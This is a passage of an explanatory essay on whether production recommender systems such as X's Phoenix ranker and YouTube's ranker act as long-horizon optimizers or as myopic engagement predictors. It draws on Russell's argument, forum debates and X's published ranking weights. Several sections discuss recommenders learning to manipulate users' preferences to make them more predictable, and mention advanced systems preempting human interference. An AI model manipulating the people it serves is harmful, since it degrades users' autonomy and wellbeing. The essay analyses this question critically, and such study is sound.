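# Are production recommender systems strong optimizers or short-sighted predictors of engagement?

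## The dispute and the terms it turns on

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user from a large pool. Facebook's news feed, YouTube's homepage and Netflix all use one. Most recommenders rank items largely by predicted engagement, meaning recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Because these systems select much of what billions of people read and watch, people who write about the risks of artificial intelligence often discuss them. Some describe them as the first optimizers to do harm on a large scale. Others find the same history reassuring, because companies have changed what their systems optimize when problems appeared. There is also no agreement on the more basic question of how much optimizing a recommender does.

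The best-known version of the warning comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argued that the way to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items presented, is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people things they already like to click on. A predictable user will click more reliably on whatever comes next. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, he argued, so an algorithm that treats the user's mind as part of its environment will learn to push people towards the extremes. He counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO, and asked readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

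### One user, one video app

Suppose a woman opens a video app. The operator has a record of what she has watched and, according to AFP's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), may also know her age, job, location and marital status. The software has to fill one screen from millions of videos. It retrieves some candidates and predicts how likely she is to click on, share or finish each one. It then combines those predictions into a single score for each video using the value formula, a weighted sum whose weights staff choose. An integrity demotion is a rule or classifier that moves some videos down the order because of their content or source, regardless of predicted engagement. The full sequence, from retrieval to the arrangement on her screen, is the ranking stack. The stack implements a policy, a rule that determines what to show her based on the data held about her.

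Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the company optimizes in place of what people care about, such as whether a user will be glad she spent half an hour watching. Nothing described so far rewards the software for changing her tastes, because that would require an objective that counts her later clicks.

In an invented example, a recommender must choose between two videos for the top slot. The user would click on a cooking video with probability 0.30 on this and every later visit. She has only a 0.20 chance of clicking on the first episode of a conspiracy series today, but showing it would raise that chance to 0.40 on each later visit. The cooking video is the better choice if only today's click counts, but the series is better if the next ten visits count too, with 4.2 expected clicks against 3.3. The horizon of an objective is how far into the future it counts consequences,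 and a system is myopic if it chooses each recommendation only for its immediate result.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on the rewards that follow its own actions, usually handles the horizon with a discount factor. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes such a system as learning the policy that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward at the next step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is zero, the system is myopic. In the example, if the visits go on indefinitely, the cooking video is worth 0.30/(1 − γ) and the series is worth 0.20 + 0.40γ/(1 − γ). The series is therefore worth more whenever γ is above one half, so changing the horizon can change which option scores higher even when the user, the videos and the proxy stay the same.

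The jump to 0.40 has at least two possible explanations, and the click log would look the same under both. The series may have changed what she wants, which would be a preference shift. Or perhaps she would have enjoyed it all along but had never come across it, in which case she now has better information about tastes she already had.

Russell's mechanism therefore needs a long horizon, but click-through, which his book defines as the probability of a click on the items presented, does not provide one. A myopic recommender can still change people. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) starts from the observation that many recommendation algorithms assume fixed user preferences, so any effect on those preferences is an unintended side effect. Such a side effect could be large and bad, but it would differ from a strategy that training selected because it increases clicks.

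### Could happen, or does happen

In April 2021, Zach Freitas-Groff (writing as zdgroff, 2021) posted *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively. He accepted that what Russell described "can and must happen" in a sufficiently sophisticated system, but he was surprised by the claim that it was already happening. He thought that making people more predictable is hard, so anything a current algorithm gained by it would be swamped by noise and by the much easier gains from showing people what they already want to click. He also separated preferences from information, much as above, saying that introducing someone to a YouTube channel makes their next clicks easier to predict without changing what they want.

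In the replies, a commenter called reallyeli saw no reason to prefer Russell's explanation to a simpler one, that people click on extreme political content and so an algorithm that maximizes clicks shows it to them. Another, nora, answered that the pressure Russell describes is real if human preferences are malleable in the relevant way and the algorithms are strong enough to detect it, and thought both conditions probably hold. Commenters then argued for a while about whether an algorithm could do any of this "intentionally". SamClarke replied that intention doesn't matter, because training keeps whichever model scores best, and if shifting preferences improves the score, that will be a model that shifts them.

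That seems right, and it led reallyeli to the most useful question in the exchange, which was whether training would select a different model if extreme content did not make people more predictable. If it would, Russell's explanation accounts for at least part of why training selects the model it does. The commenter guessed that training would select the same model anyway, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term. Evidence for Russell's version would have to show that the effect on predictability changes which model is selected. Finding that a feed contains a lot of extreme material, or even that users drift towards it, is equally consistent with both explanations.

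zdgroff added an argument about magnitudes. News channels may well change people, but through prolonged exposure. For a recommender to expose someone for that long it must recommend many videos in turn, and the clicks on those videos ought to contribute far more to its reward than any later change in the person's behavior. This is persuasive for a system that has to learn from noisy logs. It is less so for one with a very long horizon and a lot of data, where small gains per visit add up, as they do in the example of the conspiracy series.

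Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, went further in a note from about the same time than the forum post, which questions the size of an effect. Responding to the suggestion that work on recommenders would help with aligning more advanced AI, he wrote that the core feature of the alignment problem is an AI system that acts deliberately and plans in situations it has not met before, "which is not the case with recommender systems". He was also unpersuaded by the popular arguments that recommenders cause addiction or filter bubbles, though he was agnostic about the harms ("who knows if there's a major problem"). When a commenter objected that social media companies have every incentive to spend billions on reinforcement learning agents that keep people on the platform, Shah replied that this was a reason to raise the hypothesis but not to believe it.

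Shah may be right that these systems don't plan, but a policy trained over a long horizon can still behave as though it did. Training would already have selected that behavior, so the policy needs nothing resembling a plan when a user opens the app. Whether companies train such policies is a factual question about their ranking systems, and neither Shah's note nor Russell's book settles it.

### What Russell said afterwards

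Russell has restated the claim several times, sometimes with hedges and sometimes without. On a World Economic Forum podcast soon after his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, a host asked him how AI drives polarization. "We actually don't know the answer", he said, because the social media companies keep the facts private, and the data that outsiders could analyze was suggestive but not conclusive. He still said that the algorithms have learned to manipulate people, at least according to mathematical models that he and his colleagues had built. He described a policy that picks each item to maximize the long-term rate of clicking. He regarded the polarization as a by-product that the companies had probably not intended.

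Stuart Russell told U.S. senators in July 2023 that "theoretical analysis and simulations suggest" that recommenders raise engagement by manipulating users through a long process of behavior change. He added that company secrecy made it impossible to run large-scale experiments that could test this (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*).

He co-wrote the study he cited. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that systems trained by long-horizon optimization have a direct incentive to shift preferences so that users become easier to satisfy. Their argument and simulations are decent support for the claim that a recommender has this incentive if a company trains it over a long horizon, but they don't show whether YouTube or Facebook does so.

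By December Russell had dropped the qualification again. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he told a Senate forum that recommenders, in trying to maximize clicks or engagement, "learn to manipulate humans and polarize societies". He then made a different concession: "These are very simple algorithms, of course." He has never withdrawn the claim, though he has been clearer that it rests on models. He has asserted the premise about long-term training throughout without supporting it.

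### Why the strength of the optimizer matters

Behind all this is a general claim about strong optimization. An optimizer searches among possible actions for those that score well on some objective, and any objective that people write down will leave out things they care about. A weak optimizer examines few options, and mostly settles on ordinary ones of the sort its designers had in mind. It may fail, or do some damage. A strong optimizer searches so thoroughly that it finds the options with the very highest scores, and some of those score highly precisely because the objective omits something important. Serious harm is then the expected result. In Russell's version, a highly competent machine and humans who cannot specify their preferences completely are together enough to assure catastrophe. (Strength in this sense is usually called optimization power: how improbable an equally good outcome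 would be without the optimizer, often stated in bits.)

Recommenders are the favorite real-world illustration of misaligned AI. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask* (2020) introduces the problem with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary robot that turns the world into a paper clip factory, then presents YouTube's recommendations as the most alarming example so far. In the forum post that Shah was answering, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon describe the effort to raise clicks and time spent as "one of the most powerful optimization processes in the world". In October 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was quite weak and speculative. Social media is still used as a warning about AI. In *The Like Button Helped Social Media Put Profit Over People*, Rosenstein (2026) draws a lesson for AI from the button he helped to create at Facebook.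 The piece appeared a month after Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle a trial over social media addiction.

The clearest reassuring use of the example is in a 2019 exchange on Facebook, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, argued that people can correct a bad objective once its effects show. As evidence, he said that Facebook had stopped maximizing click-through several years earlier and had dropped time spent as a criterion about two years before. Russell replied that this supported his own argument, since Facebook had needed to change the objective only because it had put the wrong one into a system that was "not super-smart but it is super-powerful".

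LeCun's and Russell's arguments both depend on the recommender being a strong optimizer, but both men said things that suggest it isn't one. If it searches only shallowly, Facebook's ability to fix it is weak evidence that a system that searches deeply could be fixed. LeCun remarked in the same debate that essentially no AI system of the day was autonomous, and that trained systems carry out their task without regard to the objective. Russell can answer that if even very simple algorithms do this much damage, better ones will do more. But that follows only if the search caused the damage. The "power" he describes in his reply to LeCun is the ability to reach billions of people for hours every day. A feed that showed everyone the newest post first would have the same reach with hardly any optimization.

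### Four questions to keep apart

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "how strongly does it optimize?" as one question. It is at least four.

*What is optimized?* A model may predict clicks while the value formula rewards a mixture of actions and the company pursues profit. Vendrov and Nixon count thousands of engineers as part of the optimization process, which then includes the outer loop of repeated retraining, A/B tests (which compare versions of the product on different groups of users) and launch decisions through which a company changes its ranking stack. Rosenstein blames an economy in which addiction is more profitable than connection, so he treats the firm as the optimizer. A company could be a strong optimizer of revenue even if each model in its product is a modest predictor.

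Russell's mechanism depends most on the horizon over which the system optimizes, and designers have some choice over its length. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) mentions shortening the horizon as one way to make a system more myopic and so limit the strategies it can learn.

Whether a recommender is a strong optimizer depends partly on the set of actions it can choose from. The software in a video app can choose and order videos that other people have made, but it cannot make a new one for a particular viewer or stop an engineer from changing its weights. On the World Economic Forum podcast, Russell said that such an algorithm does not know that human beings exist, and that it treats each person as "simply a click history". The dangers he described to the Senate forum in December 2023, such as preempting human interference or acquiring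 resources, apply to more intelligent systems with a much wider range of actions.

Whether a recommender is a strong optimizer also depends on how well it achieves its objective. A system might have an ambitious objective, a long horizon and many options, and still barely outperform a crude rule. A large social effect doesn't prove that the optimizer succeeded at anything, either. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* treats social media platforms as complex systems, in which effects emerge as designers, users and creators adapt to one another. American politicians, for instance, learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. The politicians did part of the search for posts that get attention, so an account of what the recommender achieved has to exclude their contribution.

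## How a feed finds candidates and predicts engagement

X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of the code behind its For You feed, so outsiders can follow a request through it in some detail. The current system dates from January 2026, and X has added to the release several times since. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that on August 13 the company published the production code that trains and serves Phoenix, the model that finds and ranks posts. Figures from an older release still circulate. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces posts through the 2025 code, in which a model called Navi made 15 predictions per post and Phoenix was off by default.

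The live model's trained parameters remain private, according to *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release. Outsiders can work out how Phoenix turns a user's history into predictions, but without those parameters they can't reproduce its predictions for a particular person.

### From millions of posts to thirty-five

When a user opens the feed, the software gathers candidates from two places at once. A component called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. Phoenix searches the wider platform. (The August code adds another route, SimClusters, which groups accounts by shared interests. In the older release it sorted some 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities, as Bekavac and Mayer describe.)

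The search across the wider platform covers millions of posts, so it has to use little compute per post. The README that X (2026) published with its May release describes a two-tower model, in which one neural network turns the user into a vector, or list of numbers, and another does the same for each post. codepointer's *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See* explains how each tower works in the January code. The user tower is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It processes the user's features and engagement history and averages the output into one vector. The post tower is a much smaller, two-layer network that takes learned representations of the post and its author as input. The model then rescales both vectors to length one.

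The software compares a user with a post by taking the dot product of their vectors, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. Suppose the vectors had only two entries and a user's vector was (0.6, 0.8). A post at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, a post at (1, 0) would score 0.60, and a post at (0, −1) would score −0.80. Phoenix keeps the posts with the highest scores.

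X can compute the post vectors in advance, so a request needs only one new user vector and a fast search for its nearest neighbors. This makes the search somewhat less precise, because the two towers interact only through the dot product and the model can't take a particular post into account when processing a user's history. The ranking model does that for a much smaller set of posts.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, reports a pool of a few thousand candidates per request. The pool in the 2025 system was about 1,700. After scoring, the software selects 50 posts and shows 35, keeping 15 as spares because safety checks remove some posts after ranking.

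### What the ranking model predicts

The ranking model is also a transformer. Its input is the user's history followed by a batch of candidates. Each history entry identifies a post and its author, and records what the user did and in which part of the app. Stuart Russell has remarked that such an algorithm treats a person as a click history. That is almost literally true here, although the history also includes replies, blocks and other actions.

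X has also released a small version of the model. Its README, *Phoenix*, lists 127 history entries, 64 candidates per pass and 19 types of action. The production model has more layers and wider vectors, and X trains it continuously on new engagement data. For each candidate, the model outputs one number per type of action, which the software converts into the probability that this user will take that action, such as liking the post, replying to it, sharing it or blocking its author.

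Readers of the full code disagree about how many predictions Phoenix now makes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counted about sixty in August. In December Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, counted 31 scores, also with help from an AI model. X may have removed some, or the two counts may cover different things. Either way, Phoenix has no single output for how good a post is. X's staff decide what each predicted action is worth, and the value formula uses those values to combine the predictions.

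Neither README names the loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces. Engineers normally train a model with yes-or-no outputs like these on binary cross-entropy. For one action on one post, the loss is

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the predicted probability, and y is 1 if the user took the action and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gave a like a probability of 0.10 and a reply 0.02, and the user liked the post without replying. The loss is −ln 0.10 = 2.30 for the like and −ln 0.98 = 0.02 for the reply, or 2.32 altogether. If the model had given the like 0.30, its loss on the like would have been only 1.20.

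Predicting a higher chance of a like lowers the model's loss when the user likes the post and raises it when they don't, so the average loss is lowest when the prediction equals the true rate. If ten of 100 similar impressions (an impression is one showing of a post to one user) lead to a like, predicting 0.10 every time gives an average loss on likes of 0.325. Predicting 0.30 raises it to 0.441, and predicting 0.05 raises it to 0.346.

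This loss rewards accurate predictions, whether or not people like the post. A model that correctly predicts that nobody will like a dull post gets a very low loss. The software optimizes for engagement only in the next step, when it adds up each post's weighted predictions and sorts the posts by the total.

### Why Phoenix scores each post alone

A transformer normally lets every element of its input draw on every other element, through an operation called attention. X restricts this so that each candidate can draw on the user, the history and itself, but not on the other candidates, which it calls candidate isolation. At 64 candidates per pass, scoring a pool of 2,000 would take 32 passes. Without candidate isolation, a post's score would depend on which other candidates were in its pass.

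X gives consistency and caching as its reasons. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that in the August code, the server caches up to 750 scored posts for three minutes after a fresh request. If the user refreshes within that time and at least 500 are available, the server reuses their scores without running the model on them again.

Scoring each post independently saves a lot of computation, but the scores can't reflect how seeing one post changes a user's response to another. For example, a story might be told in two posts. Shown alone, the first has a 0.05 chance of a like and the second a 0.10 chance, but the second has a 0.50 chance with someone who has just read the first. Phoenix scores the two posts at 0.05 and 0.10. It has no output for the value of the pair, so it can't put the first post near the top of the feed to prepare the user for the second.

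Once the user engages with the first post, it enters her history, and the second post may get a much higher score on a later request. A separate step after scoring also compares posts with one another to spread out similar ones. Neither process plans a sequence of posts based on the engagement it will produce.

Candidate isolation prevents the ranker from planning within one screen, but whether its scores reflect effects on later visits depends on the training target. A company could keep candidate isolation and use reinforcement learning to train the model to predict a user's total engagement over the next year if the software shows her a given post now. The model would still score each post alone, but the scores would include long-term effects, including any on her tastes.

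### Where the myopia comes from

The targets that X describes are actions a user takes on a post after the feed shows it. Consistent with this, Antipov reports that a block or complaint counts for ranking only if the post appeared in that person's home feed. If many people open a post from a link in a group chat and complain about it, their complaints should not have the same effect on recommendations as complaints from people who saw it in their home feed.

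In the earlier example of the cooking video and the conspiracy series, a well-trained predictor estimates a 0.20 chance that the user clicks the first episode today and a 0.30 chance that she clicks the cooking video. If she sees the episode, her later clicks enter the log as separate examples, each with its own prediction and loss. No term in the loss credits the first episode for those later clicks. If the value formula counts only clicks, the software shows the cooking video.

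The same point holds for the training procedure itself. Call the model's parameters θ, the logged examples D and the loss L. The parameters affect the loss directly, through the predictions on those examples. They also affect it indirectly, because the deployed model helps determine which posts people see and therefore what enters the logs later. Schematically, the full effect of a change in the parameters is

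dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂L/∂D)(dD/dθ)

Ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns to match recorded outcomes, uses only the first term and treats the log as fixed. For a single prediction, the gradient with respect to the model's raw output is p − y, which doesn't include what the user does next week. In the earlier example, the gradient is 0.10 − 1 = −0.90, so training raises the predicted chance of a like.

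Russell's mechanism would have to work through the second term. He is right that predictable users would help such a model. If a user takes some action half the time, even a perfect predictor has an average loss of 0.69 on it, but if the user takes it nine times in ten, the loss falls to 0.33. A model that made its users more predictable would therefore do better on later data. But no gradient step changes the parameters because doing so would make users more predictable. The company's outer loop of repeated retraining and experiments can bring back some of this pressure from outside the loss.

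This goes further than Zach Freitas-Groff's objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, which was about the size of the gain. The incentive is absent from the calculation, so making the model larger doesn't add it. This also answers the question the commenter reallyeli asked there, at least for a single supervised run on a given log. Training would select the same model whether or not extreme content made people more predictable afterwards.

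A myopic recommender can still change people. If the first episode had a 0.35 chance of a click today, the software would choose it over the cooking video for that reason alone, and the user's chance of clicking on later episodes would still rise to 0.40. If the posts that get the most clicks now also tend to change people's tastes, an accurate predictor could push millions of people in the same direction as a side effect, and the lack of any incentive to do so may matter little to them.

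How far ahead a recommender optimizes matters for predicting what it will do. One with a long horizon should sometimes show items that get less engagement today if they lead the user to engage more later. Nothing in a myopic recommender's objective favors that trade. Finding that a feed changes people is therefore weak evidence of a long horizon, while finding that it gives up immediate engagement to change them would be much stronger evidence. Even then, a researcher would have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as a rule that gives new authors some exposure.

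### YouTube's longer targets

A recommender can predict more than clicks and still consider only one impression at a time, as YouTube's did a decade ago. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), by Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, describes the same two stages that X uses today. One network narrowed millions of videos to hundreds, and another ranked those. Ranking by click-through had favored videos with misleading titles and thumbnails, which people opened and then abandoned, so the ranking network estimated watch time instead.

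The method slightly changed the standard loss by weighting each clicked impression by how long the user then watched and giving each unclicked impression a weight of one. Suppose 100 impressions of a video lead to five clicks, each followed by four minutes of watching. The clicked impressions have a total weight of 20 and the others 95, so the model learns odds of 20/95, or about 0.21. The true average is 20/100, or 0.20 minutes per impression. These are close whenever clicks are rare, so YouTube could use the odds to estimate expected watch time per impression.

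*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019), by Zhe Zhao and colleagues, described a later YouTube ranker that predicted several outcomes at once, including clicks and watch time as well as likes and the ratings users gave to videos. Engineers manually tuned the weights that combined these predictions. The researchers acknowledged that comparing candidates with each other might produce more varied recommendations, but they chose to score each video separately, mainly because it required less computation.

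These changes improved the proxy and probably reduced the reward for clickbait, but they barely lengthened the horizon. Minutes spent on a video still measure only the result of that one recommendation, so a video that made someone watch more the following month would not rank higher for it. Phoenix's prediction of whether a user will follow an author is slightly harder to classify as short-sighted. A follow changes which posts reach the user for months afterwards, so a positive weight on follows indirectly rewards effects on later visits. But X's staff chose that weight, and the model only estimates how likely the follow is.

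### Whether a larger predictor is a stronger optimizer

Companies are now making these models much larger. *Predictable Scaling* (2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, cites two recent architectures, Wukong and HSTU, as confirming that recommendation models improve with scale along power laws, as language models do. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta is working on merging language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

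*Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026) gives the usual form of such a law:

L(N, D) = A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is now the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants found by fitting the curve. If α were 0.1, for example, doubling the number of parameters would reduce the first term by about 7%. The last term, E, stays the same however large the model and dataset become.

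The February paper argued that nobody had yet established such a law for recommendation models, and attributed this to flaws in raw interaction logs. More recent results make that hard to accept as a general claim. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) tested more than 40 changes to models, optimizers and data, increasing model and dataset size together each time. A power law fitted the validation loss extremely well in every case, even when the change made the model worse. The older claim may still hold for language models trained on raw logs.

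The returns are uneven, however. *Predictable Scaling* also cites an earlier study of a standard recommendation architecture, in which adding parameters stopped helping before adding data did. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026), an industry case study, found that recommendation tasks improved at different rates and appeared to have different ceilings.

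*Data-Efficient Scaling-Law Discovery for Recommendation Systems via Coupled Hyperparameter Scaling* (2026) describes an automated method for deciding how to enlarge ranking and retrieval models. Meta used it in 34 model iterations in its advertising business. Normalized entropy, which is cross-entropy divided by the loss from always predicting the average rate, improved by a mean of 0.66% in offline tests. The cumulative gain in the key online metric was 0.36%. A gain of that size can be worth a great deal of money to a company as large as Meta, and the figure covers only this method's contribution. Still, it is a small change in behavior for 34 iterations, and nothing in the result suggests that the models had found a new way to influence people.

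A more accurate predictor makes the ranking stack a stronger optimizer of immediate engagement, because the sorting step makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the true values of 1,000 candidate posts follow a bell curve. With perfect predictions, the software would pick a post that was, on average, 3.24 standard deviations better than the typical candidate. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with the true values, that average is about 1.94, and at a correlation of 0.7 it is 2.27. Better predictions can't raise the average above 3.24, because the software can only choose from the candidates it has.

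Another limit is the constant E, which represents what remains unpredictable about users given the data the model receives. Scaling brings the loss closer to E. Longer histories or richer data might lower E by adding information about the same users. Russell's mechanism would lower E by changing users so that they become more predictable, but adding parameters to a supervised model does not reward it for doing that.

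A larger predictor is more accurate and, over a single impression, a stronger optimizer, but its horizon and available actions stay the same. The generative recommenders in the May case study represent a user's history as a sequence of events and learn to predict the events that follow. To do this well, a model probably has to learn something about how people's tastes develop after they watch particular things. Supervised training uses that knowledge only to improve forecasts, but a company that added a reward for long-term engagement could use it to choose among the futures the model predicts.

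## Weights, filters and demotions set by people

Phoenix's predictions don't put posts in any order. The software still needs to know how much a reply is worth compared with a like, and how many likes should make up for a small chance that the user mutes the author. No log of past behavior contains those answers, because they depend on what X wants from its feed. X's staff therefore write them into a configuration file as weights. The value formula multiplies each prediction by its weight and adds up the results:

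score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability that this user will take the first type of action on this post, w₁ is the weight on that action, and so on. A few terms use a predicted amount, such as seconds of viewing, instead of a probability. Early in 2026, X described its final score as a weighted combination, but it did not publish the current weights until August.

Some people had assumed by then that X no longer needed weights. *Twitter Thoughts For You* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong about how to use X, reproduces a summary from January that said manual rules were gone and Grok, the company's AI model, determined everything, although the summary also listed a weight for each type of engagement.

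### What each predicted action is worth

These are the main weights from the file that X released on August 13:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copies the link to share it | 20 |
| Replies, quotes the post, or sends it in a direct message | 5 each |
| Follows the author | 4 |
| Shares it by the ordinary share button | 2 |
| Reposts | 1 |
| Likes | 0.5 |
| Clicks on the post | 0.4 |
| Opens an outside link | 0.2 |
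| Opens a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Each second spent on the post | 0.004 |
| Visits the author's profile | 0 |
| Blocks the author | −31.2 |
| Marks "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mutes the author | −58.8 |
| Reports the post | −234 |

Antipov and the design agency Foreground Digital, in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), both list these weights, and their figures agree wherever they overlap. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives the same values for likes, replies, copied links and reports.

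The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it, so a report doesn't subtract 234 from a post's score. Within a day of the release, people had divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and wrongly claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a comment to the code on August 14 to correct this.

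The comment also explains why the negative weights are so large. According to Antipov, X puts the average probability of a report at less than a thousandth of the average probability of a like. Suppose a user has a 0.05 chance of liking a post and a 0.00005 chance of reporting it. The like term adds 0.025 to the score and the report term subtracts about 0.012. On average, the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds, even though its weight is 468 times as large. With a weight of −1, the report term would have had no noticeable effect on anyone's feed.

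Each weight therefore reflects both how much X values an action and how rare the action is, so it is hard to infer the company's priorities from the list. Copying a link has 40 times the weight of a like partly because so few people do it. Viewing time can add more to a post's score than its weight of 0.004 suggests. If the model predicts it in plain seconds, ten predicted seconds add 0.04, which is more than a 5% chance of a like adds. A weight also affects the ranking only if the predictions it multiplies differ between posts. If every candidate had the same chance of a reply, changing the reply weight from 5 to 500 would not change the order.

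### Two posts and one weight

Suppose Phoenix has scored two posts for the same user. Post A is a pleasant photograph, with a 0.05 chance of a like, a 0.01 chance of a reply and a 0.001 chance of "not interested". Post B is an argument about politics, and its chances are 0.03, 0.03 and 0.004. Leaving out the other actions, the August weights give:

A: 0.5 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.01 − 43.2 × 0.001 = 0.0318

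B: 0.5 × 0.03 + 5 × 0.03 − 43.2 × 0.004 = −0.0078

The photograph ranks higher. If X's staff changed the last weight from −43.2 to −20, the photograph would score 0.055 and the argument 0.085, so the argument would rank higher. The user, the posts and the predictions are the same in both cases.

Suppose that, across a thousand such users, showing B instead of A produces 20 more replies, 20 fewer likes and 3 more people who mark the post "not interested". At the August weights, the replies add 100 points and the lost likes subtract 10, for a net gain of 90. B scores higher as long as the penalty for each "not interested" mark is less than 30 points. Whether 20 more replies justify annoying three more people depends on what the feed is for, so making the model more accurate wouldn't settle it.

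The large negative weights also magnify errors in the predictions that are probably hardest to make. If Phoenix predicted a 0.002 chance of "not interested" for post A when the true figure was 0.001, the post's score would fall from 0.0318 to −0.0114. An error of the same size in the chance of a like would move the score by 0.0005. Training a larger model can reduce such errors, so the value of better prediction depends partly on which predictions the staff weight heavily.

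### How the weights have moved

Twitter first published ranking weights in 2023. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* (2023), by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that a retweet is worth two likes and a reply is worth 54. Twitter had already updated the file of weights once when the Knight First Amendment Institute analyzed it in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, which notes that platforms change such weights frequently. The summary from January 2026 gives a reply as worth 27 likes, and a reply that the author then engages with as worth 150, though *Twitter Thoughts For You* suggests that these figures reflect the old system. An ordinary reply is worth ten likes in the August file.

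That may reflect a large shift away from replies, but the weights alone aren't enough to tell. The model that produces the probabilities also changed in the meantime, and a weight's effect depends on the predictions it multiplies.

Since August, the weight on "not interested" has reportedly gone from −43.2 to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 by the start of December. Each of the first two steps is an increase of exactly 10%, which looks more like a manual adjustment than a value estimated from data. Over the same period, the weight on a like reportedly rose from 0.5 to 0.708. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of the scores, since doubling every weight would double every score. The "not interested" penalty grew from 8.6 to 11.1 times the weight of a reply, but fell from 86 to 79 times the weight of a like. With the December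 weights, post A scores 0.030 and post B −0.052. The change mostly hurts posts that both draw replies and annoy people.

### Replies to friends and replies to enemies

X's best-documented change to a single weight concerns replies. A predicted reply is a proxy for conversation, but people also reply to posts that infuriate them, and a formula with one weight for all replies counts both kinds equally.

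404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study by Ziv Epstein of Stanford and colleagues. They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, asked them about their values, and collected their feeds with a browser extension. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to reflect their stated values, but the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them. People mostly liked and reposted content they agreed with, but they often replied to content that conflicted with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but Epstein thinks the algorithm learned disproportionately from them.

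The study was observational and covers a system that X has since replaced. It can't show how much of the mismatch came from the weight on replies and how much came from what was available to recommend. Its findings do fit the formula Twitter had published the year before, which gave a rare action a very large weight.

On July 13, 2026, Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced a change to the site's ranking. He said the ranking had lacked data on mutual follows, so friends appeared less often in people's replies and the reply section felt like a battleground with strangers. Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, reported the change as a boost for replies among friends. Bier had left the job by the time the study came out in August, and he then described the same change more bluntly. He wrote that the reply predictor had been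 the largest contributor to ragebait, and that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait. X had given the predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", which he said reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when the post is an original and the viewer and poster follow each other. The total of 20 is a fourfold boost rather than a fifteenfold one, and Bier probably meant the added 15.

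The boost can lift a friend's post above an infuriating post by a stranger, but it doesn't change the score of the stranger's post. Suppose the stranger's post has a 0.02 chance of a like, a 0.08 chance of a reply and a 0.004 chance of "not interested". At the August weights it scores 0.237, or 0.178 after X's discount for accounts the viewer doesn't follow. A friend's post with chances of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.001 for the same actions would score 0.082 under the ordinary reply weight. With the boost it scores 0.382 and ranks above the stranger's post. A friend's post that is unlikely to get a reply gains almost nothing.

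It is hard to say how well this worked. Bier's order-of-magnitude figure came from a short post on X that didn't explain how the company measures ragebait. Engadget's reporter wrote in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) that their own feed suggested otherwise. For *Twitter Thoughts For You*, the author had an AI model count the first 300 items in their feed after the change and found that 37% came from accounts they followed, up from 27% in April. The researcher Jonathan Stray had found 16% in his own feed in February, and two people he asked to try it got 5% and 11%. Several users in *Twitter Thoughts For You* described a feed suddenly full of friends, and one complained that the change had gone too far. The direction is clear enough, but comparing one person's feed on two dates three months apart can't isolate the effect of a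 single weight.

### What happens after the sum

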